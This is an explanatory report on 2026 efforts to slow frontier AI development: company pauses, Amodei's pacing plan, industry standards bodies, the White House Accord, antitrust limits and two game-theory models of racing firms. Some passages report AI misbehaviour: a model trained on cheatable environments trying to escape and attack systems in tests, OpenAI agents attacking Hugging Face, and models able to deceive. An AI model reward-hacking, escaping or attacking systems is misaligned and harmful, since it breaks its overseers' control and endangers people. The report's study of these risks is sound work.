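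Anthropic has more direct evidence for its spring clean-up. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat, then put it through simulated cyber tests. The model tried to escape and attack other systems, and it misbehaved more than it had before this training. Leaving the flawed environments in place could therefore have made Claude more dangerous. But Anthropic had concentrated the flawed environments for the experiment, so the result doesn't show how much the month-long freeze helped.

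A company could make its next pause more informative by giving independent evaluators its training schedule before it decides to stop. The evaluators could then check what it postponed, what continued and when work resumed. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company, who could in principle make these checks for the run it has postponed until January.

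## Pacing the Frontier: developers try to coordinate

Each pause in 2026 was one company's decision, and many employees wanted something broader. In July, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. They argued that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that society might need more time, but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has a way to slow them all down together.

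The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means limiting the speed of frontier development without stopping it. The signatories didn't ask for a slowdown, and they left open when anyone should use the tools.

More than 1,200 people eventually signed the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, the chief scientist of Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement.

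The signatories' comments show that some of them agreed on little. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that developers must coordinate to slow down the race. His colleague Joshua Achiam didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

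### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the statement he had signed, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must actually slow the rate at which they improve their models.

He gave two reasons. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which helps build the next generation. He believed this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he reached this forecast.

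Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these problems directly. He thinks an extra year or two of this research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

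His plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working inside them in a similar way.
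- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed on its own to embedded evaluators and called on governments to require them everywhere. It can't take the other two steps alone. Coordination among democracies requires Anthropic's rivals to take part and, for some kinds of agreement, government permission. Global coordination depends mostly on the US and Chinese governments.

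According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, Amodei ranks four levels of possible international agreement by ambition. The least ambitious is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compares to SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. The most ambitious is a full pause.

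### Who agreed and who refused

Altman said within hours that he agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was right but the details needed work.

Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". But he later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is a much weaker idea than Amodei's, because a company that withheld its best model from the public could still use it to build the next one.

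Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected industry-wide coordination, even though the company's chief AI scientist had signed the July statement. He thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

President Trump refused too, saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." He called the fear of AI a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The Chinese response was also hostile. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

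The two governments did agree that month to a more modest measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it in his November essay. A hotline may stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't slow AI development.

### Plans for a standards body

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun discussing a standards body before Amodei published his essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the companies' model for the body was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves.

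Hassabis had proposed such a body in July, with the backing of the US government. By late September the companies were planning to set one up without government oversight. They called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had asked Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it.

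SAFA would turn the companies' public safety promises into practical benchmarks and help developers test models before release. It might also test models itself. The US government already has a centre that does this, but people in the industry doubt it has the money or expertise to examine the newest systems properly.

SAFA would be weaker than the comparison with FINRA suggests. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business, and a federal agency oversees FINRA. Under the reported plan, no federal agency would oversee SAFA, and nothing would oblige Meta or xAI to join. The reported plans also don't include a limit on speed, though a body that tested every member's models could supply some of the measurements a limit would need.

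### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign.

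Each company promised four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. These must also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team to make sure the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator to assess them independently.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee all this and see that the company fixes any problems.

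The signatories also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it might later make sense to turn the commitments into law, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

A company that breaks these promises faces no legal penalty, though Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass audits under quite different standards.

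None of the four commitments concerns speed, so a company could keep all of them and still train new models as fast as its chips allowed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories declared that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. This is closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Amodei's, and Zuckerberg praised the result.

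The Accord could still help with pacing later. It got Meta and xAI to accept outside audits, and it gave the companies a reason to keep meeting. But using those meetings to agree on a slower pace might be illegal.

### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to produce less as illegal in itself, like price-fixing, and don't let the companies argue that it benefited the public. If rival AI companies agreed to improve their models more slowly, customers could complain that they were getting worse products than they would have if the companies had competed.

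Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978, a society of professional engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work, and it lost. A court might see a limit on AI progress differently, but companies would be taking a large risk by relying on that.

Antitrust risk can discourage companies from cooperating even if they would win in court. A contributor to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that real and perceived uncertainty about antitrust both have this effect, and that the problem is most severe for a coordinated pause. The contributor quotes a leading developer as saying it expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so too. A company may slow down by itself and hope that others follow, but agreeing with them to slow down together creates legal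 risk.

Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on pace (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The waiver would probably have to come from Congress to protect them fully, because customers and state governments could still sue if the Justice Department merely promised not to prosecute. A waiver would also allow an agreement without requiring Zuckerberg to join it.

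OpenAI says safety work needs no waiver, presumably because most of it leaves companies free to compete. If OpenAI and Google share a test for deceptive behaviour or warn each other about an attack, each can still build and sell as much as it likes. Courts generally weigh the benefits of such cooperation against any harm to competition. This reasoning would cover most of SAFA's plans, but probably not a promise to delay training the next model.

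### A speed limit in law

A law could avoid the problem, because companies would be slowing down to comply with it rather than by agreement with each other. Amodei had written in September that regulation was the most effective way to pace AI, since it also covers companies that won't cooperate. On 30 November he proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

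Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study each model before it is used to build its successor.

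Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, with an exception for safety research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly short. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe choice is to stop. After reading the new essay, he thought that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

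Häggström supposes that reaching a critical level might take six more generations of models once self-improvement takes off. The table shows the total waiting time over six generations. The last column is based on the assumption that each new model would double the speed of research, so a company that had to keep using the old one would do half as much work during the wait.

| Waiting period | Total wait over six generations | Research time lost |
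|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 60 days | about 12 months | about 6 months |
| 90 days | about 18 months | about 9 months |

The proposed law could therefore provide a good part of the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but Anthropic's own experiment, which he calls a first small step, couldn't. A company with rivals a month or two behind can't wait 90 days alone without risking its position. By early December, no rival had publicly committed to matching Anthropic's step. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, though a co-founder of its DeepMind lab had endorsed pacing.

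### What a working agreement needs

*Coordinated Pausing* is an earlier proposal for developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when they find them. It has four versions: developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, let a single auditor decide for all of them, or obey a law that requires it. In late 2026 the industry was somewhere near the voluntary version, and it would have to solve several practical problems to go further.

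#### A measure of speed

Companies can't keep to a limit on the pace of AI development unless they agree on how to measure that pace. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. The companies also don't agree on what counts as dangerous. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) notes that nine of the twelve leading developers have set thresholds for extra caution but use no common benchmark.

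Public scores are too imprecise to show whether a company is breaking an agreement to slow down. Suppose an agreement halved progress on Epoch AI's index from 14 points a year to 7. After six months, a company that continued at full speed would have gained only 3.5 points more than one that complied, and errors in the scores could easily hide that difference.

Chips are easier to count, but a limit on computing power could fail when it mattered most. In the example from Anthropic's policy, computing power and efficiency both triple each year, so companies that froze their computing power would still progress at half the normal speed. If AI then doubled the rate at which efficiency improved, progress would return to its normal speed despite the freeze. Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around limits on inputs.

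A waiting period avoids some of this, because days are easy to count. But people would still have to agree on which models advance the frontier and when training has finished, and a company could keep adjusting a model for months.

Developers could replace the speed limit with a shared trigger for pausing. In the single-auditor version of *Coordinated Pausing*, every participant stops if any participant's model fails the tests. This roughly preserves the order of the companies, so none of them loses a lead by being honest about a failure. But careful companies would have to stop when a careless one's model failed, which would give them a reason to argue about the test.

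#### Knowledge of unreleased models

An agreement also has to cover models the companies use internally. If it covered only releases, as Musk's version might, the public would see a slowdown while AI research inside the companies went on as before. The gap between public and internal models would grow, and governments would know less about how close the danger was.

Embedded evaluators could see the internal models, but companies would have to trust them with commercial secrets. The evaluators might also learn which company was ahead. Armstrong's race model suggests that they should be careful about revealing this, since two rivals who discover they are nearly level may both take more risks. The evaluators could confirm that a company was obeying a limit without publishing how capable its models were.

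#### Verification

Rivals who stand to lose billions if a company is lying won't accept its word alone. From outside, a data centre that is training a new model looks like one that is answering customers' questions. The New Indian Express illustrates the problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Satellites can't measure AI self-improvement the way they could count the missiles capped by SALT.

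This makes embedded evaluators the most important part of Amodei's plan. They were also the only part that had started, as Anthropic had begun working with them by November. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the companies aren't giving evaluators the full access they promised, because even a company with nothing to hide about safety has intellectual property to protect.

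The evaluators' independence is another difficulty. Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding has come from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. These ties don't prove bias, but a rival relying on an evaluator's assurances about Anthropic to decide whether to slow down would probably want that evaluator to have none. A shared body could choose and pay the evaluators instead.

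#### A response to cheating

If everyone else is moving at half speed, a company that secretly goes at full speed for four months gains a lead of two months' normal progress. That is more than the gap between the two best released models in September 2026. If evaluators caught the company after two weeks, it would be only a week ahead, so fast detection removes much of the reason to cheat.

Detecting a violation helps only if someone responds to it. In a voluntary agreement, the other developers can expose the cheat or speed up again themselves, but speeding up punishes everyone and ends the slowdown. (Two formal models from autumn 2026 cover whether rivals would keep such promises.) A government could fine the company or stop its training run without ending the agreement. Wagman (2026) argues similarly in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that states need shared warning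 signs and enforceable brakes more than they need trust.

#### Developers outside the agreement

Pacing depends on the whole group's lead over the nearest developer that doesn't take part, especially if that developer is careless. It doesn't require any one company to be ahead.

Suppose all the American developers go at half speed while a Chinese company seven months behind continues at full speed. The Chinese company catches up after 14 months. In that time the Americans have made seven months of normal progress, so they have delayed the next dangerous system by seven months, which is the lead they began with. If they stay at half speed after that, the Chinese company reaches that system first.

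This limits what the American companies can gain by themselves. Amodei says they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese companies. He hopes to gain a year or two, but by his figures they could gain a year at best. Moonshot was only 4.4 months behind the leader on the September scores. An agreement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alone would have gained them that much time, if Moonshot kept up its pace.

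Amodei's answer is to slow China down too, through controls on chips and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation. This might work quite well, since Chinese developers that learn from American models would have less to learn from. But Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual one. Amodei wants Beijing to cooperate on safety while the United States protects its lead, and Beijing may see the offer of cooperation as another way to protect that lead. (The treaty in *AI 2040* would deal with this by keeping developers level.)

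An agreement that included China as well as the United States could restrain about nine tenths of the world's AI computing capacity. According to the Korea Times, the United States has about 75 per cent of that capacity and China has 15 per cent. Developers elsewhere would need a long time to catch up using the remaining tenth.

If the group has no useful lead over outsiders, it can still adopt the parts of the plan that take little time. Embedded evaluators, shared incident reports and better security would make its members' own systems safer, but they wouldn't provide the extra year of research.

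### Does pacing protect the companies that ask for it?

Many critics think the companies want rules because rules would keep competitors out. Il Foglio calls Amodei's plan a sort of cartel, in which Anthropic accepts a costly constraint and then turns the cost into an advantage by asking the state to impose it on everyone else. The American Conservative argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply, and that new companies and open-source developers would suffer.

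Another critic, the technology entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would enforce the rules and be able to switch it off.

The critics are right that Anthropic would benefit from some versions of pacing. But the fact that a rule binds competitors doesn't show that it is a trick, because any solution to a race between developers has to restrain more than one of them. A boat owner who asks for a fishing quota may want both to save the fish and to keep newcomers out, and Anthropic's motives could be similarly mixed.

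Some of what Anthropic has done is hard to explain as self-protection. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), which is otherwise sceptical, accepts that embedded evaluators are a credible signal because they cost money and put confidential information at risk. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even if they comply with federal rules. A company trying to protect itself would normally oppose both.

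The design of the limit matters more than the motives of the people who propose it. A fixed cap on computing power, divided according to each company's current use, would favor the current leaders. So would requiring expensive audits of every developer, however small. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would help the leaders' rivals if "the frontier" meant the best model anywhere. The leader would have to wait 60 to 90 days each time, while a company three months behind wouldn't have to wait, so it could catch up more easily.

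## Can rival firms pace themselves? Two models from autumn 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he would probably support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei felt the same way, but thought it was very hard to get "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". The economists Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask why coordination is so difficult.

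An agreement needs less enforcement if each company would lose money by breaking it. Two economics papers from autumn 2026 model whether this could be true of AI companies. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that two profit-seeking firms can sometimes hold each other back without a law or a contract. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that developers race unless a rule binds all of them or they share every discovery.

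### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total progress it has made. If time is in years, one unit of capability is a year's progress at full speed.

A safety threshold marks how capable AI can be before it becomes dangerous. It rises at a constant rate $g$, between 0 and 1, as safety research and institutions improve. If $g$ is 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as the AI capability of a firm developing at full speed.

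There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The trailing firm's capability doesn't affect the risk.

A firm with capability $A_i$, whose rival has capability $A_j$, earns profit at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A_i-\beta A_j}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and $\beta$ is how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Since $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate $r$.

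Unlike the teams in Armstrong's one-shot race, these firms can watch each other and respond, so threats and promises can work.

### When pacing beats racing

In the simplest case, the hazard rate is a constant $\lambda$ whenever the leader is above the threshold. A hazard rate of 0.15 a year means about a 14 per cent chance of disaster within a year. Suppose the firms start exactly on the threshold. They can pace, advancing together at speed $g$ and staying safe, or race together at full speed.

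If they pace, their profits grow at the rate $g(\alpha-\beta)$. The present value of all those profits, as a multiple of current annual profit, is

$$P=\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}.$$

If they race, their profits grow faster, at the rate $\alpha-\beta$. But the firms receive future profits only if there has been no disaster by then, so the hazard works like an addition to the discount rate:

$$R=\frac{1}{r+\lambda-(\alpha-\beta)}.$$

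Pacing is at least as good as racing when the denominator of $P$ is no larger than the denominator of $R$. The discount rate cancels, which leaves

$$\lambda\geq(1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

The right-hand side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down.

A firm gives up more if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. It loses $(1-g)\alpha$ of growth from its own progress, and its rival's progress harms it as much as before. A leader on the threshold would slow down even against such a rival if the hazard were above $(1-g)\alpha$. A trailing firm can't reduce the risk by slowing down, because only the leader's capability affects it.

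The two cutoffs create three regions. The last column gives an example with invented values: $g=0.5$, $\alpha=0.4$, $\beta=0.2$ and $r=0.3$.

| Hazard rate | Stable pattern | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Racing only | Below 0.10 a year |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.10 to 0.20 a year |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Pacing only | Above 0.20 a year |

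With a hazard of 0.15, pacing is worth five years of current profit and racing four. Both firms would prefer to pace, but if each expects the other to race, both race. The model doesn't determine whether the firms will pace or race.

In the middle region, a public pledge might therefore help even if nobody can enforce it, as long as it changes what the companies expect of each other. They can back it up with a threat: both pace themselves until either one speeds up, and then both race forever. A firm that sped up would gain a small lead, but its rival would never hold back again.

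A low hazard can still be dangerous, because it gives the firms no reason to slow down. In the example, a hazard of 0.05 a year is too low to make the firms pace themselves, but ten years of racing at that hazard would bring a 39 per cent chance of disaster. The firms in the model consider only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would pace themselves more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

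### What a leader does with its lead

When the firms follow the pacing pattern, a firm that is behind always goes at full speed, and the leader chooses whether to wait. If the leader waits, the follower catches up and the two then pace together, so the leader gives up its whole lead.

Suppose the leader in the example is on the threshold and three months ahead. If it slows to half speed, the follower catches up in six months. Waiting is worth 4.77 years of current profit to the leader if both firms pace afterwards, compared with 4 for racing at once. If the follower instead keeps racing after it catches up, forcing the leader to race too, waiting is worth only 3.91. So the leader waits only if it expects the follower to pace as well after catching up.

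The follower's speed while the leader waits isn't a sign of bad faith. If the follower slowed down too, the leader would have to wait longer for it to catch up, which would make waiting less attractive. Google's release of new models in November 2026, while Anthropic was delaying its next one, therefore doesn't show that Google would refuse to pace. A rival's behavior after it has caught up is a better test.

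A wider lead makes the leader less willing to wait, because it has more to give up. In the example, it would race if it were more than about 18 months ahead. With the 1.7-month gap of September 2026, it would wait. Narrow leads undermine most safety plans that rely on one developer, but they make this kind of restraint easier. (Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold waits no matter how far ahead it is.)

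How far the firms have already gone beyond the threshold also matters, because their existing models remain dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. In the example, two firms level with each other would pause for up to about a year. If safety needed longer than that, they would keep racing, so firms that delay pacing too long might lose their financial reason to do it.

With a constant hazard, a leader either waits from the start or never waits. If the hazard increases as AI gets further ahead of safety, the leader may first race for a while, which keeps its lead the same size, and then stop to let the follower catch up.

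### Hidden models and slow detection

In another version of the model, each firm releases its AI models after a fixed lag, and its rival can't see them until then. A firm that has promised to pace itself can secretly race during that time. If the lag is three months and the agreed speed is half of full speed, the firm gains a lead of a month and a half before its rival notices. The rival then starts racing too, but can't close the gap.

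The table shows the longest lag at which pacing still works in the example, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formula.

| Hazard rate per year | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.105 | 3 months |
| 0.11 | 6 months |
| 0.12 | 13 months |
| 0.15 | 38 months |
| 0.20 or more | Any |

Anthropic held Mythos back from the public for about four months in 2026. In the example, a lag that long would prevent pacing only if the hazard were barely above the lower cutoff.

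Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by revealing internal progress. Armstrong's model gave a reason to keep such information private, but in the newer model rivals can slow down in response to what they learn.

This version also assumes that a model can't cause a disaster until its developer releases it. That is hard to accept after the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. If unreleased models are dangerous too, a firm that races in secret puts itself at risk sooner and so has less reason to cheat, but people outside the firm also have less warning.

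The July paper, *Racing to Ruin*, is more pessimistic about slow detection. In its model, a firm that stops can't start again, and the only danger comes from developing more advanced AI. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop at some point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue alone.

If firms are too slow to detect that a rival has stopped, the one that stops first falls behind while the other keeps adding to the danger. Both may then race forever, which makes disaster certain. With faster detection they eventually stop, but each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped.

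Trust matters too, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. Both firms race until disaster when trust is low, but two rational firms are very unlikely to do so when it is high. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse. A firm then loses less by waiting for proof, so one that would have stopped straight away waits for its rival instead. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

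Real companies can restart, so they risk less by stopping first. But restarts can be hard to see. OpenAI took three weeks to announce that its September pause had ended.

### What the two-firm model leaves out

The September model has only two firms, fewer than were at the frontier in late 2026. If two firms paced themselves and a third raced, the two could punish the third only by racing too, which would end the pacing. The model doesn't show whether firms could keep pacing themselves in that situation.

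In the model, safety also improves at the same rate whatever the firms do. But under Greenblatt's Plan C, a slowdown frees resources for safety research, which would raise $g$. In the example, raising $g$ from 0.5 to 0.75 would halve both cutoffs, to 0.05 and 0.10 a year. The model may therefore underestimate how willing firms would be to pace themselves.

The model assumes that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, but real developers disagree about how dangerous their AI systems are. A developer that believed the threshold was higher than its rival did could go faster and honestly think it was pacing itself, while the rival thought the developer was cheating.

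### The contest and the hazard externality

Gan models three developers during takeoff, which begins when AI fully automates software engineering. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research and keeps that share constant. It uses 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

Two forces make the developers go faster than would be best for them as a group. The first is a contest for commercial leadership. In the main case, half the industry's eventual value goes to one winner. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning, but nobody's chances improve if they all speed up equally. A developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

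Gan calls the other force the hazard externality. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys what all of them have built, but each developer counts only its own loss. With three equal developers, two thirds of the loss falls on the two that didn't cause it.

The effect of these forces is clearest when one developer considers arriving a month later. The delay itself costs it 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff, and its worse chance of the prize costs another 2.5 per cent. Its own AI accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard. So it accepts the delay only if the same delay by all three would reduce the total hazard over the takeoff by at least 0.083, or three times 2.75 per cent. (A 75 per cent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39.)

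If all three developers delay together, none falls behind the others, and a reduction of 0.0025 is enough to justify a month's delay. A developer delaying alone would need a reduction 33 times as large.

Gan compares several situations. The common rule in the table sets the research share that would be best for the three developers jointly.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
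|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule cuts research spending more than 800-fold but makes takeoff only about four times as long, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of the computing power a developer uses for it.

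The rule doesn't require any of the three developers to lead the others. But it delays the end of takeoff by 51 months, so they need a lead of at least that long over any developer outside the rule. If their lead is only 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 47 per cent, about two fifths of the reduction they would get from a 51-month lead.

### One developer's restraint

Gan also works out what happens if one developer limits its own research and its two rivals respond as they like. The last column is calculated from his formulas. If no developer limits its research, each has a 33 per cent chance of winning the prize.

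| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three did the same | Restrained developer's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |

If one developer almost stops, it achieves 27 per cent of the common rule's benefit. Most of that comes from its own lower risk. The chance of catastrophe would fall to about 61 per cent even if its rivals carried on as before, so their response lowers it by only about four more percentage points.

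When one competitor is nearly out of the contest, its rivals may slow down, because each is more likely to win and so has more to lose from a catastrophe. But if the prize were smaller relative to what developers keep anyway, the others would speed up when one slowed slightly.

These results partly contradict Kaplan's claim that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models. In Gan's model, a reduction of 18 percentage points is a large benefit to everyone. But the developer gives up nearly all its chance of the prize to achieve it, so a company that cared only about its own payoff wouldn't do this. The size of the benefit depends on assuming that each developer contributes an equal share of the danger.

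### More developers, or no secrets

An extra developer makes each existing developer race harder, because it has one more rival to beat to the prize and a larger share of the damage from a catastrophe falls on others.

To isolate this effect, Gan assumes that adding developers doesn't increase the industry's total hazard if they all keep the same research share. If each developer instead adds its own fixed amount of hazard, individual developers may slow down as the field grows, but the overall chance of catastrophe still rises in the cases he calculates, which go up to five developers.

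Complete openness has the opposite effect. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, they would all be equally advanced, and nobody could gain an advantage by speeding up. Each developer's research would also make everyone's AI more dangerous, including its own, so the developer would take the whole increase in hazard into account. Gan finds that the developers would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule.

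This kind of restraint works only if nobody can get a lead. Real open-weight releases fall well short of that condition because they come late, companies keep much of their research private, and foreign rivals can use whatever they publish. Gan's model also covers only the loss of control over AI. If terrorists or hackers could use the published findings, openness might add more danger than the slower pace removed.

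### The White House Accord

Gan concludes that the White House Accord won't slow the race, because it audits safety without limiting speed. Each developer still has as much to gain from arriving early. Turning the Accord's commitments into law wouldn't change this.

The audits could still reduce risk if they led companies to do more safety work. If each developer used 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4 per cent.

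Developers would also offset some of the extra safety by going faster. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and developers kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 per cent. But they would raise their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, so the chance would fall only to 66 per cent.

Gan probably exaggerates this effect, because the developers in his model lose nothing when they stop serving customers. When they use 25 per cent of their computing power for safety, they put the other 75 per cent into capability research and leave none for customers. Real companies need the income from those customers. The model also leaves out how well audits find problems, though finding problems is the main thing the Accord's supporters hope audits will do.

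### How much depends on the inputs

Gan doesn't predict that a race would produce an 18-month takeoff. He takes that figure, and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. He assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, then calculates how strong the contest must be to make them do so. The 69 months and the value of one developer's restraint follow from these judgments, not from data on real companies. (He used Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and says he checked all its output.)

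He also tries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The common rule then lowers the chance to about 4 per cent, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Developers acting alone demand about seven times as much safety from a month's delay as they would together, instead of 33 times.

The contest also accounts for less of the problem in the 25 per cent case. Its share depends on which force Gan removes first, because the contest and the hazard externality make each other worse. In the 75 per cent case, removing the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe to 12 per cent, while removing the hazard externality lowers it to 33 per cent. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule is 65 per cent in the 75 per cent case and 44 per cent in the 25 per cent case.

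The model no longer applies if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, because developers would then put more than half their computing power into research even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers have produced median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, though not specifically for a full-speed takeoff.

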